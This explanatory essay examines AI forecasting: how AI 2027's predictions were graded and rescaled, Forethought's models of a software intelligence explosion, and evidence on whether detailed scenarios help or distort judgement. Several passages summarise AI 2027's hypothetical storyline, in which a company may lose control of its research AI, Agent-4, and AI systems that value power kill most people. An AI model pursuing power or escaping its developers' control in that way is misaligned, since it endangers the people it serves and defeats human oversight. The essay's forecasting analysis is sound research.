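Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where the story did well, so its score is higher when averaged over predictions than over categories. To take invented numbers, suppose those seven each score 1 and the other eight, spread over four other categories, each score 0.5. The average over predictions is (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5)/15, or about 0.73, while the average over categories is (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5 = 0.6.

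The authors prefer the lower figure because they are more uncertain about what a given amount of computing power will achieve than about how much of it companies will buy. That is a sensible reason, and to their credit, they didn't choose the more flattering total. But someone else could reasonably have weighted the categories differently, so the 65% is much less precise than it sounds.

It matters because the authors use the pace to rescale the story's later dates. In the story, takeoff runs from January to December 2027, which is 21 to 32 months after publication in April 2025. At 65% of the pace, everything takes 1/0.65 times as long:

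$$\frac{21}{0.65}\approx 32 \text{ months}, \qquad \frac{32}{0.65}\approx 49 \text{ months}.$$

That puts the takeoff between December 2027 and May 2029. The same calculation with the other averages gives:

| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the story) | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 84% | May 2027 | June 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | November 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | May 2029 |
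| 58% | April 2028 | November 2029 |

Depending on the averaging method, then, takeoff begins anywhere from May 2027 to April 2028.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also adjusted the dates because they expect spending on computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly in future. They set their new model so that takeoff would happen at the rescaled dates without this slowdown, then added the slowdown, which put takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The model leaves out the possibility that AI also speeds up hardware research, which would make takeoff earlier.

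The rescaling assumes that one number describes both ordinary progress in 2025 and runaway progress during the takeoff. There is little reason to expect this, because the scenario extrapolates trends through the end of 2026 and then relies on AI speeding up its own development. *AI 2027* warns that its forecast through 2026 is much better grounded than the rest, and that progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than it shows. If AI research is hard to speed up, the takeoff could take a decade even if 2025 matched the story closely. Both authors had later medians for full coding automation than mid-2028, so they don't rely on the rescaling alone either.

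### Checks from outside, and what is still to come

The people who graded AI 2027 also wrote it, so they have an interest in the outcome. But they published a spreadsheet of their quantitative predictions and results, and outsiders can check many of these, including benchmark scores, reported revenue and METR's measurements. Uplift and the size of training runs are harder to check, because the best evidence is inside the companies. Epoch AI's analysis of the 2025 survey is a useful comparison, but members of the AI 2027 team helped write it.

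Outside commentators have relied partly on the authors' grades and sometimes misread them. In the discussion at Second Thoughts, someone took a score of 80% to mean that AI companies were earning 80% of the predicted revenue. One of the graders replied that the score was an average of revenue and valuation, that revenue was ahead of the prediction, and that its lead had grown since the grading. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog posted an estimate from ChatGPT that the overall pace had reached 70% by mid-March 2026. This adds little independent evidence, since a language model can read the original grading. An assessment by people who chose their own measures and weights would be more valuable.

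The end of 2026 will be a harder test. If AI is keeping pace with the scenario, Lifland and Kokotajlo expect to see by then a leading company with $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion, an uplift of 1.9, and an 80% time horizon of 120 hours, or about three working weeks. In METR's May 2026 results, Anthropic's Mythos preview had a horizon of 3.1 hours. Reaching 120 hours would take another 5.3 doublings, or one about every six weeks for the rest of the year. The grade of 1.04 for 2025 therefore covers only the period before the scenario's predicted progress becomes very fast.

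It may also be difficult to tell whether AI reaches that target, because METR's tasks become less informative as AI becomes too capable for them. The uplift figure is also hard to determine. The median respondent in Anthropic's survey of its technical staff thought AI doubled their coding productivity, but the authors believe this means much less than a doubling for AI research as a whole, because experiments also need computing power. They doubt that anyone will be able to say confidently at the end of 2026 whether takeoff will begin in 2027.

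The predictions graded so far don't include the events that made the scenario famous. In the story, China steals the leading AI model in early 2027, the model's successors automate research and become superintelligent, and a committee of officials and executives must decide whether to slow down. If it doesn't, AI systems with goals of their own kill nearly everyone in 2030. An accurate revenue forecast for 2025 is very weak evidence for any of this, because someone who expected AI to remain safely under human control could have made the same forecast.

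The AI 2027 team was unsure about many of the details. In the story, the AI systems come to value things that are useful for almost any goal, such as power and resources, for their own sake. Lifland told AXRP that the team had given this outcome a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

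## How does Forethought reason about AI futures that no expert has seen?

*AI 2027* combines automation, takeoff and politics in one story, so someone who doubts it may struggle to say which part to reject. Forethought, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson's research group, usually splits such a future into separate questions. Will AI automate AI research? If it does, will progress then speed up or slow down? If it speeds up, how far can it go before it hits a limit? Nobody has seen any of this happen, but a researcher can take each question in turn, assuming the earlier steps have happened, then build a model, state a probability and publish the assumptions behind it.

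An official can then combine Forethought's answer to one question with someone else's answer to another. Suppose the official thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will have fully automated AI research by 2032, and accepts a 60% chance that automation would lead to several years of progress in one year. The chance that both happen is 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%. If there is news about automation, the official can update the 40% without changing the 60%.

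Forethought is fairly modest about this method and doesn't claim that it should replace expert opinion. When it asks for donations, Forethought points to the influence of early writers on AI risk, such as Nick Bostrom and Paul Christiano, but adds that they didn't get "everything, or even most things, right". In an application on the funding site Manifund, it lists missing a crucial consideration and choosing the wrong frame among the most likely causes of its failure. Anyone who works this way runs that risk, because even a well-ordered chain of conditional questions can omit the most important one.

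### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of progress in technology as a whole, not only in AI, within a few years.

The main reason is that companies can add AI researchers much faster than societies can add human ones. As an invented example, suppose human research effort grows 4% a year, doubling in about 18 years. If AI already does as much research as people do, and AI research effort triples every year, total research effort doubles in the first year.

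Doubling research effort doesn't double progress, because ideas get harder to find and much research has to wait for something physical, such as a clinical trial. But according to a forum post introducing *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, we should still expect something like a century of progress in a decade even if AI never sped up its own development, computing power soon stopped growing and algorithms improved more slowly. An official who thinks an intelligence explosion is a fantasy therefore needs another reason to dismiss the paper. A better reason would be doubt about its condition that AI "meaningfully substitutes for human researchers", since AI that writes excellent code but can't run a chemistry laboratory would meet that condition only in some fields.

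MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such a period to bring a rapid series of hard-to-reverse decisions, which they call grand challenges. Their examples include new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies, races to grab resources in space, and digital beings that may deserve moral consideration.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people can't always wait and delegate these challenges to future AI systems, even though AI advanced enough to cause them should also be good at solving them. If a small group uses AI to seize power, for example, everyone else loses the chance to ask a wiser AI system what to do about it. Speed is also a problem, because faster science doesn't by itself speed up parliaments or treaty negotiations. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945. At ten times the pace, governments would have had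 about eight months between the two.

The official can accept this case for preparing early while doubting that the century-in-a-decade scenario is likely. How likely it is depends partly on whether advances in AI speed up further AI research.

### The returns parameter

Once AI does the research, better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work.

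In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson weigh these effects with one number, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. "Software" covers algorithms, data and every other source of AI progress except extra computing power.

In the simplest version, research effort grows exactly in step with software. Doubling the software takes a 2^(1/r)-fold increase in cumulative effort, so each doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. By then the AI workforce has doubled as well. The time for each doubling therefore changes by a factor of

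$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}=2^{\,1/r-1}.$$

If the first doubling takes one month, this gives:

| r | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.38 | 1.19 | 25 months |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 6 months |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 3 months |

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. At r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would take about nine months in total, which is absurd in the same way as AI 2027's superexponential curve. Any serious version of the model therefore needs a ceiling on progress.

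In the row for 0.8, the explosion fizzles as progress slows down, but it could still be the fastest AI progress anyone has seen. Software improves a thousandfold in about two years. If software efficiency now triples every year, which is one common estimate, the same improvement would take more than six years at today's pace.

Other researchers use the same quantity. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call it the return to research. In a standard economic model of innovation, with algorithmic efficiency A and research effort R, it is

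$$\dot A = R^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}, \qquad r=\frac{\lambda}{\beta}.$$

Here Ȧ is the rate at which efficiency improves, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The table uses λ = 1, which means that doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of improvement. If researchers duplicate each other's work, λ is lower and the factor becomes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)). Each doubling then differs less from the last, but the dividing line stays at r = 1.

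Nobody can observe r in a world where AI does all the research, so Eth and Davidson have to rely on limited data about how software responded to human effort in the past. In a comment on Forethought's Manifund application, a reader called Serhat complained that the estimates of r for computer vision run from 0.8 to 2.4, which includes values both below and above the threshold at which the model predicts an explosion. In the simplest version of the model, each doubling would take 19% longer than the last if r were 0.8, and a third less time if r were 2.4. Serhat also objected to measuring research effort by the number of researchers, and to extending past trends into a very different future.

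These are fair objections to anyone who says r is above 1. They are weaker against someone who says it might be, because an estimate that ranges from below 1 to above 1 doesn't justify confidence in a fizzle either.

### From a range to a probability

Davidson and Houlden took up the next question in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). They assume that AI has just automated AI research, hold computing power fixed, and simulate what follows. The outcome depends mainly on three inputs:

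- how much faster software progress becomes as soon as automation arrives, for which they use a range of 2 to 32 times
- r, which they put between 0.4 and 3.6
- how far software can still improve before it reaches its limits, with r falling as it gets closer

A computer draws a value for each input, runs the simulation and repeats this many times. Davidson and Houlden conclude that there is about a 60% chance that AI makes more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it makes more than ten.

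The table above roughly reproduces the 60% threshold. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to computing power, so three years of AI progress from software alone requires about six years of software progress. At a tripling per year, that is roughly ten doublings. The middle of their first range is an eightfold speed-up, so the first doubling takes about a month. On those numbers, the ten doublings fit within a year if r = 1 but take longer if r = 0.8.

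Forethought's result therefore depends heavily on its range for r. It spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, which puts the chance that r starts above 1 at ln 3.6 / ln 9, or about 58%. Moving only the lower end of the range from 0.4 to 0.2 would cut that to 44%. Forethought has to use judgement to choose the lower end because the evidence doesn't establish which value is right.

Estimating the limits on software takes even more judgement. One author explained in a reply to a reader that he had interviewed various people, asked them to guess how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain, and had others review the results. He agreed that it was "totally fair" to say the true uncertainty was much wider than the simulation allowed, which would put more probability on really dramatic explosions. So an official who trusts the 20% figure is partly deferring to those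 interviewees' guesses, though the official can at least find that out.

### Can more researchers help without more chips?

The most common objection to the argument is that AI research needs experiments, which require chips. A million AI researchers would be of little use if they all had to wait for the same computers.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of developing AI models went on researchers' pay. If a company spends its money sensibly, an input's share of spending shows roughly how much a little more of it would help. Doubling the number of researchers alone would then multiply research effort by 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. On that basis, progress would speed up only if r exceeded 3, which is close to the top of Davidson and Houlden's range.

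The obstacle is larger still if researchers and chips are complements, meaning that neither is much use without more of the other. One standard formula for combining research labour L with computing power for experiments E, each starting at 1 and counting equally, is

$$R=\left(\frac{L^{\rho}+E^{\rho}}{2}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

When ρ is negative and E stays at 1, even an infinite supply of researchers can't raise R above 2^(−1/ρ). The cap is a factor of 2 at ρ = −1 and 32 at ρ = −0.2. Nobody knows ρ well, and a small change in it can determine whether the bottleneck stops an explosion almost at once or leaves room for a very large one.

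Davidson has replied that the number of chips doesn't fix the number of useful experiments. AI researchers could test ideas on smaller models, plan each test more carefully and stop failing ones early. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. If a doubling of software doubled both the researchers and the experiments, research effort would double too, and the threshold would fall from 3 back to 1. This argument works for ideas that a company can test with little compute, but less well for ideas whose value can only be seen in a model as large as the best existing one.

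In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to settle the question with data from leading AI companies. Researchers and computing power looked like good substitutes when Whitfill and Wu counted all experiments alike, but like strong complements when they assumed that experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, and Whitfill and Wu seem to agree, since they are among those colleagues.

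### How strong is the feedback now?

By 2026 there was some evidence from companies where AI already did part of the research. Cunningham and eight other economists used it to estimate whether the feedback could keep AI progress accelerating without further growth in human staff or computing power.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. Following one turn of the loop shows how the estimate works:

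1. Algorithmic efficiency triples, which past data suggest adds about 7 points to the index.
2. Each point makes AI research about 9% more productive, so 7 points multiply research effort by about 1.9.
3. Historically, research effort and algorithmic efficiency both grew about threefold a year, which makes r about 1. Another equally fast tripling would therefore take three times the research effort.

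Since 1.9 is less than 3, the loop can't sustain itself. Each point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% to keep it going. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI isn't in a self-sustaining acceleration, but that the 9% figure has been rising and could soon cross that threshold.

That conclusion is fragile. The tripling of efficiency is an estimate for pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model. Cunningham and colleagues also list estimates of 2.5 for pretraining at the largest scale, and of 3.5 and 10 for the whole process of building a model. Putting these in place of 3, with everything else unchanged, gives:

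| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the threshold falls below 9% and the answer reverses. But research effort may also have grown more than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding by AI had risen a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth in effort would lower r and raise the threshold again.

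The 9% is the weakest number. It comes from what engineers say about their own productivity, and their reports vary from 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey to roughly 4 times in an Anthropic document. Engineers can misjudge this badly, as METR's earlier trial with open-source programmers showed. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a second method, which multiplies the share of research spending that goes to running AI by 0.15 to 0.3. This method gives 9% only if running AI takes up 30–60% of research spending, and they think the share is still low. The method's inputs are old and come from two unrelated studies, so it doesn't refute the 9%, but it suggests that the loop may be weaker than the surveys imply.

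METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note in which two of the economists discuss an earlier version of the paper, calls the calibration "very loose" and says they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Anthropic, which can observe its own research directly, takes a similar position in a more urgent tone. Its *When AI builds itself* says that AI is already speeding up the company's work, and that AI that designs its own successor is neither here yet nor inevitable.

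These findings are consistent with Davidson and Houlden's 60%, which applies only once AI has automated the research. In their simplest case, tripling the software triples the research effort, whereas Cunningham and colleagues find that today it multiplies the effort by about 1.9. Automation would close that gap. Progress after that would depend on r, and the economists' central value for r is 1, which is exactly the threshold. An official who hears that "the feedback isn't strong enough" should ask whether that means now or after automation.

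The 2026 papers also describe how an acceleration could start and then stall. AI may improve only some of the algorithms a model needs. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs on the chips. If that code already achieves 50% of the possible efficiency, AI can double its efficiency only once. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), Cunningham suggests that AI agents will do well where they can try ideas cheaply, such as finding better ways to prompt a model, and worse at pretraining, where it takes a long time to learn whether a change works at scale. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a delay between an improvement in AI and the faster research that results from it, and allows for some of the gain to be lost along the way.

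An acceleration could also stay narrow, with AI becoming very good at optimising AI but improving much more slowly at medicine or engineering, where data are scarcer and results harder to verify. A software intelligence explosion could then happen without MacAskill and Moorhouse's century of progress. That progress could also happen without a software intelligence explosion, since their argument doesn't depend on the feedback loop.

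### What the official can check, and what not

Forethought's papers let a busy official reject one assumption and keep the rest of the analysis, whereas the same official can only accept or reject Jack Clark's verdict as a whole. Someone who thinks chips are the bottleneck can lower r and see how far the 60% estimate falls. Two advisers who disagree about an intelligence explosion can find out whether they disagree about r, the limits of software or automation itself, and then look for evidence on that point.

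Few people will do this. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind who was distributing grant money, supported Forethought while saying that he had "not personally engaged much" with its work. He deferred to several people he respects who think well of it, and was open about doing so, as Clarke would want. People also defer when they choose a career from 80,000 Hours' ranking of the world's problems, which Forethought says its research strongly influenced.

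Even a diligent reader has to take some things on trust. Checking whether r is 0.8 or 1.2 takes economic training and data that AI companies mostly keep to themselves. The model's structure is even harder to dispute than its inputs, because the reader would need to think of an effect that is missing from it. Comparing several models helps only a little, since Cunningham and colleagues build theirs on earlier work by Davidson and others. If that framework is wrong, all the models that use it will be wrong too.

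Serhat asked Forethought which findings would convince it that a major part of its research agenda was wrong. Cunningham and colleagues suggest some measurements that could do this for the explosion papers. Companies could publish how much of their research spending goes on running AI, since no public figures exist. An easier step would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If most managers said extra researchers would barely help without extra chips, the official would have good reason to put the chance of an explosion well below 60%.

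## Does writing a detailed scenario improve judgement or distort it?

A model such as Forethought's covers only the questions its authors thought to ask. People who write scenarios say that writing a story helps them find some of the missing questions, because they have to keep deciding what each company and government does next. But psychologists have found that detail can make a story seem more likely than it is. Both effects matter to the official, who could write a scenario but will more often read one.

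In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* on jasmi.news, Kokotajlo described the benefits of writing detailed scenarios. Working through the future year by year in 2021 led him to wonder what chatbots would say once everyone was asking them about their feelings. He guessed that companies would train them to give a dull official answer, and that customers would then demand more personality. While writing a later, unpublished scenario, he noticed that companies a few months behind the leader would have a new reason to call for safety rules.

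His favourite example is the lie detector. In a war game the team ran while writing AI 2027, players proposed using very capable AI to build one that works on people. The American and Chinese leaders could then question each other every day about whether anyone was breaking a treaty. This made possible treaties that neither side would otherwise have trusted. But the president also used the device to test his own people's loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander adds the complication that officials could lie to the president about the real plan and then send him to take the test.

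These are good questions, but raising them is not the same as forecasting more accurately, and the evidence for the benefit is mostly testimony from people who like the method. The lie detector idea also came out of a game with several players, so some of the credit belongs to the group discussion.

A scenario with dates also exposes its writer to criticism, which Kokotajlo thinks is part of the reason so few people write one. If two people each write one, they can find where their scenarios diverge. They may agree about the next three years, after which one expects an intelligence explosion and the other expects AI to transform the economy gradually. At one workshop, participants wrote scenarios for three hours and taped them to a wall in order from fastest to slowest.

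There are few good rival scenarios. A contest for them drew about 15 entries, most of which Kokotajlo considered weak. In one, life stayed normal until a superintelligence suddenly hacked its way out of a data centre. In another, a speech by the Pope led to global governance. He would most like to see detailed scenarios from optimists at AI companies, who he says are too busy to write them. Until they write some, an official who reads every detailed scenario available may mostly be reading the work of people worried about fast AI progress, and shouldn't count their agreement as evidence.

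### Testing a policy with a story

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes that anyone who recommends a policy should test it by trying to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. At each step, they ask what happens next and whether anyone in the scenario is acting against their own interests for no reason. If they can't write such a scenario, that counts heavily against the policy.

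The AI Futures Project uses the world of AI 2027 to test a law that makes AI developers pay for the harm their systems cause, even if they were careful. In the scenario, OpenBrain is using a system called Agent-4 to speed up its research 50-fold, and doesn't know whether Agent-4 shares its goals. OpenBrain must choose between carrying on, when it may lose control of Agent-4, and stopping, which would give up its two-month lead over a Chinese competitor. The project struggles to find a moment when the liability law would change this decision, because nobody has suffered any damage yet, and if Agent-4 does take over, there may no longer be courts where anyone can sue.

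A supporter of the law can reply with a different story, in which a criminal uses a publicly released model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital sues, and the developer builds better safeguards into its next model. Liability works here because the courts still function after the harm. The AI Futures Project accepts this kind of reply but wants the supporter to say how likely the second story is and how far they had to depart from their usual expectations to write it. The exercise has shown that liability is a policy for misuse and does little about a race. That doesn't refute the law, but it is useful to an official who was counting on the law to address both.

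The test also revealed a contradiction in the AI Futures Project's own plans. Its next scenario had the United States and China agreeing to pause before either built a superhuman coder. While writing it, the team realised that a robust agreement would need technology to verify compliance, much of which didn't exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and this changed what they recommend governments do now.

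Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, because the person who wants the policy to work also decides what happens in the story. The AI Futures Project itself compares a scenario to the blueprint in a bid for a construction contract. A client can reasonably reject a firm that has no blueprint, but shouldn't hire a firm just because it has one.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, shows how much a scenario's writer can decide. It is a recommendation, not a prediction, in which the American and Chinese governments make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), America is wise "by narrative fiat", while its rivals have to behave believably. China, for instance, accepts partly because it is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie. This is a sensible way to examine whether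 China would agree, but an official can't use it to judge whether an American president would make the offer, which is at least as doubtful.

Readers of the project's blog raised the related problem that real leaders often act from ego or whim, so a story in which everyone follows their incentives may be less realistic than it looks. Kokotajlo answered that a plan may rely on a leader acting irrationally as long as it includes an argument that the leader probably will. Kokotajlo uses the incentives test as a check and doesn't claim that the world is in equilibrium.

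### Why added detail is persuasive

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, since the longer story is true only if the shorter one is. People often judge the more detailed story to be more likely, an error that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known experiment, published in 1983, students read about Linda, an outspoken and very bright woman who had cared deeply about social justice as a philosophy student. Of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

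Tversky and Kahneman also tested this on professionals. At a forecasting conference in Istanbul in 1982, they asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The average answer was 0.14%. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would also suspend relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though both events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, and people seem to have judged how coherent the story was.

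An official could make the same mistake with AI. "AI systems kill most people in 2030" may sound absurd. "Two countries race, the leading company ignores a warning, and its AI systems kill most people in 2030" may sound more likely because it gives a reason, though it describes only one way the first outcome could happen.

However, the Istanbul result doesn't show which group was further from the truth. The first group may have given too low a number because it didn't think of Poland. In that case, hearing the story would have improved its estimate of a suspension, even though the second group's number was still too high for the two events together. A scenario can reveal a real path to an outcome and also make that path look too probable.

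Asking for counts instead of percentages can reduce the error. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one, 65% of respondents gave a higher figure for the second group. Only 25% did this when asked how many of 100 men fell into each group. An official could similarly ask in how many of 100 possible futures the whole story happens, and in how many the ending happens, with or without the rest. Nobody seems to have tested whether this works for stories about AI.

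### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Splitting one outcome into several has a similar effect. In a 1994 study by Tversky and Derek Koehler, students estimated that 58% of deaths in the United States were from natural causes. Other students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. Each named cause reminded people of deaths they might otherwise have overlooked. The true figure was over 90%, so in this case the detail made the estimate more accurate.

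In his 2005 book, Philip Tetlock reported exercises that tested whether scenarios help experts forecast. Specialists and non-specialists judged the possible futures of Canada, where Quebec might secede, and of Japan. They then worked through scenarios that divided the broad outcomes into more specific ones and described how each could come about. Tetlock had hoped this would open the minds of experts who explain everything with one big idea, but it had little effect on them. The flexible experts, who were normally the better forecasters, found merit in too many of the scenarios. The probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to well over 100%, and their forecasts became less accurate.

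For example, suppose an expert gives Canada an 80% chance of staying together and a 20% chance of breaking up. She then reads about four routes to a break-up and gives each one 10%, but keeps the 80%. Her probabilities now add up to 120%, and if she scales them back to 100%, the chance of a break-up becomes 40/120, or 33%, though she has no new evidence about Canada. If Canada then stays together, her Brier score worsens from 0.04 to 0.11.

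Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow found the same tendency in judgements about the past. They asked experts how likely the Cuban missile crisis had been to end more violently than it did. Experts who first divided the violent endings into types, such as local or wider and conventional or nuclear, thought violence had been more likely than the other experts did.

These experiments are a good reason to check that one's probabilities add up, but a weaker reason to expect scenarios to make AI forecasts worse. Canada didn't change much, so anything that made change look likelier reduced accuracy. AI benchmark results did change, and the superforecasters who gave a 2.3% chance to gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 might have done better if they had written out four ways it could happen. Making drastic outcomes seem likelier could still mislead them about human extinction, where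 nobody knows whether their estimate of 0.38% is too low.

### Ten steps at 80%

Critics of scenarios often multiply. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is

$$0.8^{10}\approx 0.11.$$

Each step looks safe, but the story will probably not happen. Even with 95% for every step, the chance is only

$$0.95^{10}\approx 0.60.$$

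Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that the probability of AI 2027 happening exactly as written is "extremely small", but he expects broad similarities between the story and what happens.

A detailed story's low probability doesn't refute the broader claim it illustrates, because other stories can have the same ending. AI 2027 has Vice President Vance winning the 2028 election, which Kokotajlo calls a best guess that nobody should read much into. If someone else wins, the story is wrong, but AI may still have automated AI research. There could be 500 different stories in which AI does this by 2030, only one of which can come true. If each has a 0.1% chance, the broader claim has a 50% chance.

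Anyone who multiplies the probabilities of a scenario's steps should first remove the steps that the conclusion doesn't need. If only five of ten steps are necessary and each has an 80% chance, the chance that all five happen is about 33%. The steps may also depend on each other. If the first has an 80% chance, and each later one has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is about 50%. In this case, a critic who gives every step 80% without assuming the earlier ones have happened will underestimate the chance of the conclusion.

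Readers can't tell from a story which of its steps are necessary, so they can spend their time arguing about details that make no difference. The AI Futures Project lists the first problem among the drawbacks of scenarios, along with the awkwardness of writing that something happens "with 38% probability" in the middle of a narrative.

### Trials of scenario planning

Scenario planners hope that seeing contrasting futures will make people less sure of any one of them. Few researchers have tested this with a control group, and the results are mixed.

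In 1993 Paul Schoemaker reported experiments in which MBA students gave ranges they expected to contain some uncertain quantity. People usually make such ranges too narrow, and the students widened theirs after working with scenarios. Schoemaker thought scenarios offset overconfidence with another bias, because vivid detail makes remote possibilities seem more likely. But a wider range is an improvement only if the original was too narrow, and a result from students in a classroom may not hold in other settings.

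Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf published an experiment with about 250 management students in 2013. Scenario planning made the students less sensitive to how a choice was worded and improved their decisions on a business case. The experiment did not test real decisions with consequences over ten years, which scenario planning is meant to help with.

In a 2015 study, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues asked professionals about long-range investments in freight transport before and after working through several scenarios. The scenarios didn't consistently change how confident the professionals were, but they did tend to move them towards more flexible investments. That could be the more valuable effect for an official, who may never find out the right probability but can choose a plan that is easy to change.

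The trial closest to forecasting comes from the Good Judgment Project. In its first year, it randomly assigned volunteers to an hour of training in probability, including base rates, to training in scenarios, or to no training. The scenario training taught people to imagine more possible futures, and warned them against predicting too much change and giving probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported in 2014 that both kinds of training improved accuracy, but the probability training helped more. So scenarios needn't harm forecasts if people know about these errors, although most of the questions in the trial resolved within months.

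None of these studies asked anyone to write something as long as AI 2027. Nobody has compared people who wrote such a scenario with similar people who spent the same months on something else.

### One vivid story or five contrasting ones

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* (2025) has five scenarios, compared with one in AI 2027. Each scenario has two endings. In "Plateau", AI runs short of good training data and settles into useful but narrow applications. In "Big AI", a few companies dominate. The other three cover diplomacy, an arms race and a rapid takeoff.

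The centre, a European think tank, began with 25 factors that could change what policymakers should do, and cut them to nine that seemed fairly independent of each other. It treated each as a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold. Nine questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of answers. The team then removed combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it judged that there would be no arms race without automated AI research, which alone eliminated 128 combinations. It grouped the rest into about ten storylines and revised them with feedback from 20 experts, none of them from AI companies.

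In the first draft, an arms race led to open conflict. Some reviewers expected a long stand-off instead, so the team wrote both endings. The official could therefore see that the experts disagreed, which a survey median would not have shown.

The Centre for Future Generations considered giving each scenario a likelihood but decided against it, to keep attention on the decisions that lead to each future. This avoids false precision, but an official using the scenarios still has to decide how to spend a limited budget. Without numbers, many people tend to treat the options on a list as equally likely, so five scenarios would get 20% each. That would be a mistake here, because the number of scenarios of each kind doesn't show how probable that kind is. The team left out futures with powerful, freely available models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters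 more to policymakers.

*AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), has five scenarios built from six uncertainties. GO-Science warns that they aren't mutually exclusive, because the real future will have elements of each, so their probabilities wouldn't have to add up to 100%. The scenarios also leave out any action by the UK government, so that officials can add a policy to each and see what it changes. Using several scenarios for scenario scrutiny, instead of one, makes it harder to write a scenario to suit the policy.

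Several stories don't necessarily represent several independent opinions. The centre's reviewers included Kokotajlo and Lifland from AI 2027 and Tom Davidson from Forethought, and its projections of computing power use AI 2027's as a benchmark. The resemblance between its takeoff story and AI 2027 therefore isn't independent evidence for that story.

*Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, from the research group Convergence Analysis, recommends scenario planning because neither AI expertise nor forecasting predicts AI reliably. People can still check planning scenarios that have dates. The centre estimated scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, starting from 0.75 in 2024. Its slower scenarios add roughly 0.05 to 0.1 a year, reaching about 0.8 to 0.85 by the end of 2025, while its takeoff scenario reaches 1.21. Epoch AI used a result of 1.13 for the 2025 survey. The two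 baselines differ, so the comparison is rough, but 2025 looked much more like the fast scenarios. An official who had given all five scenarios equal weight could have shifted some weight away from "Plateau" by New Year, though one good year on one benchmark doesn't rule out a plateau later.

### What readers remember

AI 2027 reached millions of readers, including Vice President Vance, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Kokotajlo thinks most readers understand that it describes one possible future among many, though some think its authors are more confident than they are. He has no survey to back this up, and the people who write to him aren't a random sample.

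An exchange on the AI Futures Project's blog shows how the misunderstanding arises. A reader accused Kokotajlo of having told everyone that there was a year left, or maybe two. Kokotajlo called this uncharitable, since the authors had always given distributions. The reader replied that many people attach high confidence to 2027 because the project became famous for that year. Both had a point, since the distributions were public but the scenario's title contained a single year. People who retell the scenario are more likely to pass on its title than the distributions.

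Stating the probability next to the story helps some readers more than others. In 2009, Nathan Dieckmann, Paul Slovic and Ellen Peters studied how people use forecasts that combine a stated likelihood with a narrative, such as a forecast of a terrorist attack. People who were good with numbers paid more attention to the likelihood. Those who were less good with numbers relied more on the narrative, so stating the likelihood may not help them as much, even though the story influences them more.

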